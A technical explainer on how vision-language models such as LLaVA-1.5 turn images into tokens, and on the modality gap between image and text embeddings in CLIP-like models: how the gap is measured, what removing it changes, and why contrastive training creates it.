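# Projection adapters and the modality gap in vision-language models

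## How an image becomes input to a language model

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Developers usually build one by joining two existing networks: a vision encoder, which turns an image into a set of vectors (lists of numbers), and a language model, which predicts text. An adapter, a much smaller module between them, learns to turn the encoder's vectors into vectors the language model can take as input. Some adapters, called projectors, convert each vector separately with a linear map or a small neural network. Others, called resamplers, use a fixed number of learned queries to gather information from the whole image.

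Inside vision-language models, and in some of the encoders they start from, image vectors and text vectors tend to lie in separate regions. Researchers call this separation the modality gap, a modality being a kind of input such as image, text or sound. The gap bears on whether a model uses the same internal features for an image of a dog and the word "dog", and on how researchers could tell. This question comes up early when trying to explain a model's answer about an image. If the features are the same, what researchers have learned about them from text carries over to images; otherwise, they have to redo much of that work.

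### One image through LLaVA-1.5

Studies of this kind usually use LLaVA. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version, which used a single matrix as the adapter. Later that year, Liu, Li and colleagues replaced the matrix with a two-layer network, raised the image resolution and named the result LLaVA-1.5 (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). Its image encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of image and text encoders that OpenAI released in 2021, and its language model is Vicuna, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. LLaVA-1.5 is now old and small, but Đukić, Lebailly and Tuytelaars still chose it for their experiments in *Semantic Consistency of Vision Tokens* (2026) because its training recipe and data are public.

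The encoder takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide. *Beyond Token Stacking* (2026) gives the number of patches as HW/P², where H and W are the image's height and width and P is the side of a patch. Here that is 576 patches, in 24 rows of 24. Each patch starts as 588 raw numbers (14 × 14 pixels in three colours), which the encoder turns into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The encoder also adds an extra vector at the front, called the class token, to collect information about the whole image. All 577 vectors then pass through 24 layers. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes information between positions, so each patch's vector soon depends on the rest of the image as well as its own patch.

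LLaVA-1.5 takes the vectors as they stand one layer before the end, drops the class token, and passes the other 576 to the adapter. The adapter is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), here two linear maps with a smooth nonlinear function, GELU, between them:

$$p_i = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 v_i + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector of patch i, with 1,024 numbers, and $p_i$ is its visual token. The token has 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter model and 5,120 in the 13-billion-parameter model, as in the shapes given in *X-LLaVA* (2024). The same weights apply to every patch and no information passes between patches at this step, so 576 vectors go in and 576 come out, in the same order. Other models use fewer tokens, such as Google's Gemma 3, which encodes a larger image of 896 by 896 pixels but pools the result into 256 visual tokens.

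A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number. The model uses that number to look up a row of the embedding matrix, a table with about 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers in Vicuna 7B. That row is the token's vector, so at this point the word "dog" has the same vector in every sentence. Visual tokens don't come from this table, so they can fall anywhere in the 4,096-dimensional space and may not be close to any row.

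The software then puts the two kinds of vector into one sequence. For an image of 576 patches followed by $T$ text tokens, the sequence is $[p_1, \dots, p_{576}, e_1, \dots, e_T]$, in the notation of *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), which leaves the number of patches general. With a 20-token question, about 97% of the sequence comes from the image. LLaVA's actual prompts also include a few words of text before the image.

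From here on, the language model applies the same layers to every position. Vicuna 7B has 32 of them. Each layer reads from the residual stream, a running vector at each position, through a linear projection and adds its output back to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Attention copies information from one position's stream to another's, which is how details of the dog in the picture reach the position where the answer begins. It copies only forwards along the sequence, so a question that comes after the image does not affect the states at the visual tokens.

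### Frozen weights and a loss on text

LLaVA is trained in two stages. In the first, only the adapter learns, while the image encoder and the language model are frozen, meaning their weights don't change. In the second, the adapter and the language model train together while the encoder stays frozen. LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 image-caption pairs for the first stage and 665,000 examples of instructions and answers about images for the second.

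Both stages minimise the same quantity, the language model's surprise at the correct text:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i}, \text{image})$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_K$ are the tokens of the target text. As Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models*, point out, this gives the visual tokens only indirect supervision. No term measures how far a visual token lies from any word embedding. A visual token is good if it makes the right caption more likely, wherever in the space it happens to be.

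Liu and colleagues describe the first stage as training a visual tokenizer that is compatible with a frozen language model. This is more exact than their other description, aligning image features with the language model's word embeddings, which suggests more than the loss supports. Skipping this stage lowered accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 90.92% to 85.81%. That drop is evidence that the stage is useful, but it doesn't establish where the image vectors lie relative to the word embeddings.

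### Contrastive training

CLIP's own training does compare image vectors with text vectors directly. The measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, and it ignores length.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes training on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. A batch holds N pairs, with N = 32,768. The image encoder produces one vector per image and the text encoder one per text, and a linear map on each side takes these into a common space, the shared embedding space. Training then raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Writing $s_{ij}$ for the cosine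 similarity of image i and text j, the loss in the image-to-text direction is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

The text-to-image loss swaps the roles of image and text, and CLIP averages the two losses. This is the InfoNCE loss, a name from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). The fraction is the probability a classifier would give to the true text among all N candidates. With N = 32,768, guessing at random gives a loss of log N, about 10.4.

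Dividing by a small τ, the temperature, magnifies small differences in similarity. If an image has two candidate captions, the right one at similarity 0.30 and the wrong one at 0.20, the right caption gets a probability of 0.52 at τ = 1. At 0.07, where CLIP's training starts, it gets 0.81, and at 0.01 it gets 0.99995. CLIP learns its temperature along with its weights, but the developers capped the scaling factor 1/τ at 100, so τ can't fall below 0.01. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) reports that CLIP's temperature ends up at that minimum.

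This loss depends only on the differences between similarities, so adding the same constant to every similarity leaves it unchanged. A true pair with a similarity of 0.30 is therefore as good as one at 0.90 if the false pairs are also 0.60 lower. The resulting space works well for ranking. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its vector with the vectors of sentences such as "A photo of a dog" and picks the most similar. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark this way, without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images.

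### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature here is a direction in a model's activations that represents some recognisable property of the input, such as "dog" or "text in French". Single neurons rarely correspond to such properties, so researchers look for the directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rebuilds an activation vector x from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. In a common form it computes $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and then $\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$. Training minimises the error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the size of f. Each entry of f is a latent, and its direction is the matching column of $W_d$. Researchers label a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, so the label is a hypothesis that depends on which inputs they examined.

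### Three spaces and two gaps

The steps so far involve three sets of vectors that are easy to confuse because people call all of them "image embeddings".

| Place | Vectors for one image (LLaVA-1.5 7B) | Text counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's shared embedding space | 1 vector of 768 numbers | 1 vector per caption, from CLIP's text encoder |
| The encoder's patch vectors | 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers | none |
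| The language model's residual stream | 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers, at every layer | 1 vector per text token, at every layer |

LLaVA never computes CLIP's image embedding in the shared space. CLIP makes that embedding by passing only the class token's final state through a last linear map. LLaVA instead uses the output of the second-to-last of CLIP's 24 layers. This is set by the feature layer value of −2 in *llava-1.5-7b-hf / config.json*, hosted by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Under the default setting, the code of vLLM, a program for running language models, also removes the class token from the encoder's output. LLaVA leaves out the linear map and CLIP's entire text encoder as well.

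The choice of layer was empirical. In the original LLaVA, features from CLIP's last layer gave 89.96% on ScienceQA, 0.96 points less than features from the second-to-last layer. Liu and colleagues suggested that the last layer concentrates on global properties of the image at the expense of local detail. In *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small LLaVA-style model on each of the 24 layers in turn. The second-to-last layer beat the last on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images (33.7 against 30.6), but lost to it on CV-Bench, which tests counting and spatial relations (44.3 against 46.7). Layer 18 did better than either on CV-Bench. The second-to-last layer is therefore a sensible default, but not the best choice for every task. CLIP's structure also gives a reason to distrust the last layer's patch vectors. The loss does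 not depend on them, whereas the patch vectors one layer earlier affect it by feeding the class token through attention.

Even these earlier patch vectors had no caption to match in training, and they do not always describe their own patch. Đukić and colleagues compared CLIP's patch vectors with those of DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, in which patches of one object resemble each other. Many of CLIP's vectors follow the same pattern. Others, scattered across the objects in the picture, resemble one another and carry information about the whole image. Đukić and colleagues then tested five models (two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and three of Gemma 3) on CV-Bench with one group or the other removed from the input. In all five, removing the vectors that follow DINOv2's pattern hurt performance more. A visual token at the position of the dog's ear may therefore hold little information about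 the ear, which makes the token harder to label.

"Modality gap" refers to two different measurements. The first compares one vector per image with one vector per text in CLIP's shared embedding space. A common summary is the gap vector, the mean of the image vectors minus the mean of the text vectors. Mager and colleagues use its length, and also the accuracy with which a linear classifier can tell the two kinds of vector apart. The second compares visual tokens inside the language model with either the rows of the embedding matrix or the states of text tokens at some layer. Krojer and colleagues compare them with both, and *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports partial alignment with the input embeddings.

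The gap in CLIP cannot simply carry over into the language model. The adapter takes patch vectors from before CLIP's projection into the shared space, and the text vectors they are compared with come from Vicuna, which had no part in CLIP's training. Even if the patch vectors carried a constant offset, the adapter's first linear map could cancel it by adjusting its bias $b_1$. A gap inside the language model therefore needs its own explanation, and a method that closes the gap in CLIP may not close the one in LLaVA.

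Neither gap settles whether the model uses the same direction to represent a pictured dog and the word "dog". Suppose that each state in the residual stream is the sum of a content vector of length 1 and a modality vector of length 3, and that all these vectors are perpendicular to one another. The image of a dog is then "dog" plus three times "image", and the word is "dog" plus three times "text". Their cosine similarity is only 0.1, while the words "dog" and "cat" have a similarity of 0.9. Yet layers read by linear projection, so a later layer that reads along the "dog" direction gets exactly the same value from the image and the word. Real activations are messier, and whether they have anything like this structure is an empirical question. Testing this requires identifying the direction that carries "dog" in each modality, checking whether it is the same one, and changing it to see whether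 the model's answers change in both cases.

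## The gap between image and text embeddings, and what removing it changes

CLIP scales every image and text embedding to length 1, so all of them lie on one sphere in its shared embedding space. Image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of that sphere, and this separation is called the modality gap. Liang, Zhang and colleagues named the gap in *Mind the Gap* (2022). They found it in CLIP and in contrastive models that pair text with video, medical images or amino-acid sequences.

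### Measuring the gap

The usual starting point is the gap vector. For n images with embeddings $x_i$ and n texts with embeddings $y_i$, it is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i = \mu_I - \mu_T$$

Liang and colleagues computed it for CLIP on 5,000 pairs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions, and got a length of 0.82. Two points on the sphere can be at most 2 apart. Expanding the square gives the number a more practical meaning:

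$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 = s_{II} + s_{TT} - 2\,s_{IT}$$

Here $s_{II}$ is the average cosine similarity between two images, $s_{TT}$ between two texts, and $s_{IT}$ between an image and a text, whether or not they match. With $\lVert\Delta\rVert = 0.82$, two items of the same kind are on average about 0.34 more similar than an image and a text.

The gap vector depends on the data as well as the model. Restrepo, Martins and colleagues measured the length of the mean vector for each kind of input in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings* (2026). This length is near 1 when all the embeddings point in almost the same direction. For CLIP's image embeddings, it was 0.97 on a set of chest X-rays and 0.69 on a set of everyday photographs. The average similarity of two images is the square of that length, so it was about 0.94 for the X-rays and 0.48 for the photographs.

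A second measurement is linear separability, meaning how well a flat boundary divides images from texts. In CLIP, such a boundary divides them almost perfectly. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) examined CLIP's 512-coordinate vectors before they are scaled to length 1. Two coordinates were enough to distinguish MS-COCO images from captions with 100% accuracy, and nine in total served to mark whether an input was an image or a text.

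The same image vectors fill a thin shell around their mean, with almost none near the mean, and the text vectors fill another shell around theirs. Each shell is an ellipsoid because some coordinates vary much more than others, and it is tilted because coordinates are correlated. The centre of each shell lies about as far from the origin as the shell's typical radius (0.94 times that radius for images, 1.03 for text). Scaling the vectors to length 1 squeezes each off-centre shell into a cone.

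Separability doesn't measure how far apart two clusters are, since a boundary can divide tight clusters perfectly even if they almost touch, and the distance between means doesn't reflect the clusters' shape. A third kind of measurement compares the whole distributions. One example is the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far, on average, the points of one cloud would have to move to turn it into the other. Another option is to check whether texts lie farther from their nearest images than images lie from each other.

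None of these is a measure of quality. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026) trained 30 CLIP models on the same data, combining five sizes of image encoder with six sizes of text encoder. The distance between means fell roughly steadily as either encoder grew, apart from a small rise for the two largest image encoders paired with the largest text encoders. But for most image encoders, performance on new tasks peaked at a moderate size of text encoder and then declined. Larger text encoders also left matching images and captions farther apart, even though the means moved closer together.

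### A two-coordinate example

A small example shows how a model can match images to captions perfectly and still have a large gap. Let a and b be unit vectors that stand for content, and add one more coordinate that records only the kind of input:

$$x = (0.8\,a,\; 0.6), \qquad y = (0.8\,b,\; -0.6)$$

Both embeddings have length 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. If their content is either identical or unrelated (perpendicular), only a few similarities are possible.

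| Pair | Similarity | After dropping the last coordinate and renormalising |
|---|---|---|
| Image and its caption | 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 | 1 |
| Image and unrelated caption | −0.36 | 0 |
| Two unrelated images | 0.36 | 0 |
| Two unrelated captions | 0.36 | 0 |

The gap vector has length 1.2. An image's own caption is still easy to find among other captions, because its similarity to the image is 0.28 and theirs is −0.36. But if the search also includes other images, an unrelated image ranks above the right caption, with a similarity of 0.36. Dropping the last coordinate fixes this and loses no information that distinguishes images from each other or captions from each other, because its value is the same for every image and the same for every caption. In real embeddings it varies between captions, which causes most of the problems with removing the gap.

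### Moving the two clouds together

Liang and colleagues tested what the gap does to CLIP's loss by moving the embeddings without retraining the model. They shifted every image against the gap vector and every text along it, then scaled the results back to length 1:

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i - \lambda\Delta}{\lVert x_i - \lambda\Delta\rVert}, \qquad y_i' = \frac{y_i + \lambda\Delta}{\lVert y_i + \lambda\Delta\rVert}$$

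Varying λ narrows or widens the gap. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82 and rose as the image and text embeddings moved closer together. At higher temperatures this rise gradually disappeared, and closing the gap lowered the loss. The experiment only shifted the embeddings along one line, so some other arrangement without a gap might have a lower loss. Mager and colleagues therefore call the original distance a local minimum.

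In the two-coordinate example, by contrast, shrinking the last coordinate and renormalising stretches the content part, so the advantage of the right caption over a wrong one grows from 0.64 towards 1 and the loss falls. Unlike the example, CLIP makes mistakes, and stretching magnifies those too. When Levi and Gilboa moved the image shell towards the origin and left the text where it was, the loss fell for images that CLIP already matched correctly and rose for those it matched wrongly. The total loss was lowest near the shell's existing position.

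A lower loss does not necessarily mean better results on a particular task. Liang and colleagues also tried different gap sizes on five classification tasks. The best gap was larger than the original for three tasks and smaller for two. Most of the gains were under one percentage point. The largest was on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, where a smaller gap raised accuracy from 54.1% to 56.5%. Each gain uses the best result from a range of gap sizes, so gains of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence that the size matters.

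The effect on offensive errors was somewhat clearer. Given photographs of faces and a list of labels that included "thief" and "gorilla", CLIP assigned an offensive label to 15.7% of the photographs of white people. Widening the gap to 0.97 reduced this to 13.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The rate for most other groups started much lower and fell slightly or stayed the same. Much larger or smaller gaps made one kind of offensive error or another more common.

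### Four operations on one direction

These results are mixed because "removing the gap" can refer to several operations, and because tasks differ in which similarities they compare. Sharma and Saxena (2026) worked this out for CLIP and for SigLIP, a similar model from Google, in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*.

In 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, the direction v along which the pooled image and text embeddings varied most nearly coincided with the direction between the image mean and the text mean. It carried between 94.4% and 99.9% of the squared distance between the two means, and it hardly changed when computed from a different half of the data. Position along v also separated images from texts perfectly in every combination, while random directions did no better than chance.

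The coordinate of an embedding z along v is $\beta_z = z \cdot v$, and $m_I$ and $m_T$ are the average coordinates of images and texts. The remainder, $z_\perp = z - \beta_z v$, is perpendicular to v. Sharma and Saxena compared four operations, and the last three columns below give the average change each one made. Standard retrieval means finding the caption for an image or the image for a caption. In mixed retrieval, images and captions are ranked together in one list.

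| Operation | New vector | Classification accuracy (points) | Standard retrieval (mean recall) | Mixed retrieval (NDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average coordinate | $z - m\,v$, with $m = m_I$ or $m_T$ | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Project out v | $z_\perp$ | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Project out v and renormalise | $z_\perp / \lVert z_\perp \rVert$ | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Centre | $z - \mu$, with $\mu = \mu_I$ or $\mu_T$, then renormalise | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

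Mean recall is the share of queries with a correct answer in the top 1, 5 or 10 results, averaged over those three cutoffs. NDCG@10 ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant items appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

To see where the changes come from, split each coordinate into its average and a deviation, $\beta_x = m_I + r_x$ for an image and $\beta_t = m_T + r_t$ for a text. The similarity then becomes

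$$x \cdot t = x_\perp \cdot t_\perp + m_I m_T + m_I r_t + m_T r_x + r_x r_t$$

When captions are ranked for one image, $m_I m_T$ and $m_T r_x$ are the same for every caption and cannot affect the order. The term $m_I r_t$ can affect it, because it adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each caption's score regardless of the image. If $m_I$ is 0.6, a caption whose coordinate is 0.05 above average gains 0.03 on every image, which is enough to reverse the order of two captions with close scores. Subtracting the average coordinate removes this term, and projection also removes $r_x r_t$. The two operations have nearly the same effect on results, so $r_x r_t$ evidently matters little.

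### Why the same operation helps one task and harms another

In classification, each caption describes a class, so the fixed bonus favours some classes over others. Subtracting the average coordinate from the images changed 27% of Sharma and Saxena's predictions. Of all the test images, 7.8% went from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right, which lowered accuracy from 60.71% to 58.65%. The remaining changes replaced one wrong answer with another. The bonus therefore helps slightly on balance, as expected, since CLIP was trained to optimise the full similarity with the bonus included, but it harms many individual predictions.

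Centring raised classification accuracy instead. Ignoring terms that are the same for every caption, centring before renormalisation subtracts $\mu_I \cdot t$ from the score of caption t, where $\mu_I \cdot t$ is the caption's average similarity to all images. This removes the whole advantage of a caption that resembles every image a little, whereas subtracting the average coordinate removes only the part along v and may leave the rest unbalanced. This is a plausible reason for the different outcomes, though Sharma and Saxena did not isolate it.

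Renormalising after projection does the most damage. Projection removes an embedding's coordinate $\beta$. Since the embedding has length 1, the remainder has length $N = \sqrt{1 - \beta^2}$, which still depends on the coordinate's magnitude. Renormalising sets this length to 1 and so removes that information too. Suppose an image has coordinate 0.6 and two captions have coordinates −0.6 and −0.5, with remainders at cosines of 0.50 and 0.48 to the image's remainder. The full similarities are about −0.04 and 0.03, so the second caption scores higher. It still scores higher after projection, by 0.33 to 0.32. After renormalisation the scores are 0.50 and 0.48, so the first caption scores higher.

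Sharma and Saxena checked this account by putting the length back. For a query q and a candidate c they used the score

$$S_\gamma(q, c) = \frac{q_\perp \cdot c_\perp}{N_q\,N_c^{\,1-\gamma}}$$

With γ = 0 this is the renormalised similarity, and with γ = 1 it restores the candidate's length. For an image looking for its caption, they derived the value

$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\lvert m_I \rvert}{\lvert m_T \rvert\, s}$$

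where s is the average cosine between the remainders of matching pairs. It exceeds 1 because the length also has to stand in for the deleted term $m_I r_t$. In the example above, the caption with the longer remainder is also the one with the smaller penalty along v, so giving extra weight to length makes up for part of what projection removed.

Projection with renormalisation cut mean recall from 0.851 to 0.707, and the corrected score raised it back to 0.844. This supports the explanation, but using a single constant exponent for all models and datasets raised recall to 0.841, so most of the recovery doesn't depend on the exact formula. Predictions for a model with a different architecture had the correct direction for 10 out of 12 effects but mostly the wrong size.

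In mixed retrieval, where the query is a caption and the candidates include both images and other captions, the product of average coordinates is no longer the same for every candidate. It is $m_T^2$ for a caption and $m_I m_T$ for an image. In the two-coordinate example these are 0.36 and −0.36. The difference of 0.72 is larger than the 0.64 that separates matching from unrelated content, so unrelated captions rank above matching images. Deleting the direction removes this bias, but it also loses some useful information about individual captions.

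Sharma and Saxena tested this strictly, counting only matching items of the other modality as relevant. With the original embeddings, NDCG@10 was 0.0002 because items of the query's own modality filled the top of the list. Projecting out v raised it to 0.216, and centring raised it to 0.242. Removing a random direction had no effect, and removing the second most important direction raised it only to 0.0013. The gap direction was therefore responsible for most of the failure, although many other errors remained at scores of about 0.2.

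### Search across images and text

Centring was already used as a practical fix for this kind of search. In *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first demonstrated the problem by taking a collection of text documents and replacing more and more of them with screenshots of the same text. Because the content stayed the same, an ideal system would do equally well at every stage. CLIP scored an NDCG@10 of 0.22 with text alone, 0.02 when 99% of the documents were screenshots, and 0.36 when all of them were. At 99%, the few remaining text documents outranked nearly every relevant screenshot. Li and colleagues got nearly the same curve when they gave all screenshots a similarity of zero, which supports their explanation.

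Li and colleagues' method, GR-CLIP, subtracts a mean from each embedding before computing cosine similarity. It uses separate means for queries, text documents and images, because the embeddings of short queries and long documents lie in different regions even though both are text. They estimated each mean from about 10,000 training examples. The OVEN dataset has unusually short queries and needed its own query mean.

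MixBench, a benchmark built to test GR-CLIP, contains equal numbers of image-only, text-only, and combined image-and-text documents. Averaged over its four datasets, GR-CLIP improved NDCG@10 for every model tested, by between 9 and 26 points. The largest gain was for a SigLIP model, which rose from 0.41 to 0.67. VLM2Vec, which gets its embeddings from a full vision-language model and needs about 75 times as much computation, scored 0.63. VLM2Vec still scored higher on the MS-COCO part, but its training had included MS-COCO.

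Centring also helped with documents that contain both an image and a text. The simplest way to represent such a document is a weighted average of its two embeddings. With the original CLIP, this average usually did worse than the better of the two embeddings alone. After centring, a weighted average did better than either. This is consistent with the two embeddings containing complementary information that the large constant offset between them had obscured.

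The results for supervised classification are less clear. Restrepo and colleagues closed the gap by various amounts, concatenated each example's image and text embeddings, and trained a linear classifier on the result. Closing part of the gap usually improved performance, but closing all of it sometimes reduced performance slightly, particularly for medical models on photographs of the retina. A linear classifier with a bias term can cancel a constant shift, as LLaVA's adapter can, so the shift itself cannot have changed the information available to the classifier. The differences in performance probably came from renormalising afterwards, which stretches the remaining differences between embeddings, or from how quickly the classifier learned.

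### Robustness to small changes

A shift can be useful even when it changes no rankings. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) studied robustness, which they defined as the share of images whose nearest caption stays the same when the caption embeddings are slightly disturbed.

Their method moves the captions towards the images along the gap vector, after first removing from that vector any part that lies within the space the captions span. If V holds the main directions of that space, the corrected gap vector is

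$$\Delta' = \Delta - V V^\top \Delta$$

All captions have the same coordinate along Δ′, so moving them together along Δ′ changes an image's squared distance to every caption by the same amount, and the nearest caption stays nearest. Skipping renormalisation afterwards avoids the damage that Sharma and Saxena found.

Closing the gap helps when there is noise. In the two-coordinate example, the squared distance from an image is 1.44 to its own caption and 2.72 to an unrelated one. Moving the captions by 1.2 along the last coordinate reduces these to 0 and 1.28, so the difference stays at 1.28. But a small disturbance to a caption changes its squared distance to the image by an amount that grows with the distance between them, so noise has less effect once the gap is closed.

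Chowers and colleagues tested several models on image classification and multiple-choice questions about images, adding random noise to the caption embeddings. Robustness to the noise rose steadily as they closed the gap and fell as they widened it, while accuracy without noise did not change. Closing the gap also made the models more robust to rounding embeddings to a small number of levels, which a search system might do to save memory.

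They also tried rewording the text, which is closer to what happens in practice. Rewording doesn't fit their assumptions, because it moves embeddings mostly within the space of captions and hardly at all along the gap. Accuracy on reworded answers still improved as they closed the gap. The distance-based explanation doesn't fully account for this improvement, so the improvement is less certain to hold for other kinds of rewording. The case for closing the gap is strong for random noise and rounding.

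### What subtracting a mean leaves in place

Image and text embeddings can have the same mean but be spread differently around it. If images varied strongly along a direction in which captions did not vary, centring would align the means, but many images would still be recognisable as images by their position along that direction. Sharma and Saxena found that images and texts remained distinguishable after centring in 21 of their 23 combinations.

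Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, measured the difference that remains after centring in six contrastive models, using embeddings that a sparse autoencoder had approximately reconstructed. In the smaller of two CLIP models, centring reduced the distance between means from 0.723 to 0.009, but the Wasserstein distance went from 0.679 to 0.686. In SigLIP, the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.940 to 0.669. Wasserstein distances before and after centring are only roughly comparable, because centred embeddings spread out over the sphere and so lie farther apart. Removing the autoencoder's image-only and text-only latents instead of centring reduced the CLIP model's Wasserstein distance to 0.355, so centring had clearly left a difference between the image and text distributions.

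That difference did not harm retrieval. The share of queries with the right answer in first place rose slightly after centring, from 88.2% to 89.8%. Liang and colleagues' shift, taken far enough to bring the means together, lowered it to 70.4%. Centring puts the shared mean at the origin, whereas the shift puts it at the midpoint between the old means. That midpoint becomes part of every embedding, and its similarity with each candidate acts as another fixed bonus or penalty.

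The mean image and text embeddings also change with the data. Dhimoïla and colleagues computed the means on LAION, a large collection of web images and texts, and subtracted them from MS-COCO embeddings. The distance between CLIP's image and text means fell only from 0.812 to 0.354. A single gap vector therefore does not fully describe a model, and someone who removes a gap measured on one dataset should check how much of it remains on another.

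Subtracting the mean also leaves the difference between any two image embeddings unchanged before any renormalisation, since $(x - \mu_I) - (x' - \mu_I) = x - x'$. The same is true of captions. If the direction from cat to dog differs between image and caption embeddings, centring cannot align the two directions.

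## Why contrastive training leaves a gap

CLIP's training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption, but it can still leave the two far apart as long as mismatched pairs are even farther apart. This is because adding the same constant to every image-text similarity doesn't change the InfoNCE loss.

How much closing the gap would lower the loss depends on the temperature. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.28 to its own caption and 0.10 to each of the other 32,767 captions in a CLIP-sized batch. Its loss is then $\log(1 + 32{,}767\,e^{-0.18/\tau})$. At τ = 0.01 this is about 0.0005, close to the minimum of zero. At τ = 1 it is about 10.2, barely below the 10.4 from random guessing. Raising the similarity to its own caption to 1 and lowering the others to 0 would reduce the loss by only about 0.0005 at τ = 0.01, but by about 0.8 at τ = 1.

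Closing the gap would therefore do little to reduce the loss of a low-temperature model that ranks captions correctly. This doesn't explain where the gap comes from or why training often widens it.

### A gap acts like a higher temperature

Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, study a simplified model in which one coordinate is γ for every image and −γ for every text. The remaining coordinates hold unit content vectors $a_i$ and $b_j$, scaled down so that each embedding has length 1:

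$$x_i = \left(\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,a_i,\; \gamma\right), \qquad y_j = \left(\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,b_j,\; -\gamma\right)$$

The similarity that enters the softmax is

$$\frac{x_i \cdot y_j}{\tau} = \frac{(1-\gamma^2)\,a_i \cdot b_j - \gamma^2}{\tau}$$

The term −γ² is the same for every pair, so it cancels. The remaining factor, 1 − γ², has the same effect as raising the temperature to τ/(1 − γ²). The two-coordinate example in the previous section has this form with γ = 0.6. At τ = 0.01, its loss equals that of a model with no gap at a temperature of about 0.016.

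A higher effective temperature raises the loss slightly when the model is right and lowers it a lot when the model is wrong. Suppose each image has two candidate captions. For 19 images out of 20, the right caption's content similarity is 0.5 higher than the wrong one's, and for the remaining image it is 0.2 lower. At τ = 0.01, the average loss is 1.00 without a gap and 0.64 with γ = 0.6. The gap reduces the average because nearly all of the loss comes from the single error.

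Mager and colleagues derive the general version. As τ approaches zero, the loss for image i becomes approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_i \approx \frac{\max_j s_{ij} - s_{ii}}{\tau}$$

The contrastive loss is zero if the right caption ranks first. Otherwise, it is the gap in similarity between the top-ranked wrong caption and the right one, divided by the temperature, which is very small. Encoders that cannot correct the ranking can still lower the loss by bringing all the similarities closer together, and moving images and texts apart is one way to do that.

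Liang and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation of six image-text pairs on a three-dimensional sphere. In two of the pairs, each image was closer to the other pair's text than to its own. At low temperature, moving the texts towards the images raised the loss. When they removed the mismatch, this no longer happened.

Early in training, nearly every pair is mismatched. Yaras and colleagues prove that if the content vectors start out random and evenly spread, the gap grows at first, and grows faster when the starting temperature is lower. They also initialised CLIP 100 times and trained it for ten steps each time on MS-COCO pairs. The gap grew in every run, by about 0.15 on average.

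### Where the two encoders start

Some of the gap exists before training begins. Liang and colleagues found that an encoder with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, which they call the cone effect. Pairs of photographs had an average similarity of 0.99 in an untrained ResNet, a common type of image network, compared with 0.56 in a trained one. Feeding the untrained network random noise instead of photographs gave much the same result, so the cone does not come from the data.

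The cone comes mostly from the nonlinear functions between layers. Stacks of random linear layers without these functions produced hardly any cone. ReLU, for example, sets negative coordinates to zero, so even vectors that pointed in opposite directions end up at most 90° apart. Liang and colleagues prove that a wide random layer followed by ReLU almost always brings two vectors closer in direction, unless they were already very close. Each additional layer narrows the cone.

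The direction of the cone depends on the random initial weights. When Liang and colleagues initialised one network 25 times and gave it the same data, the embeddings formed 25 distinct clusters. CLIP's two encoders have different weights, so their embeddings also start in different places.

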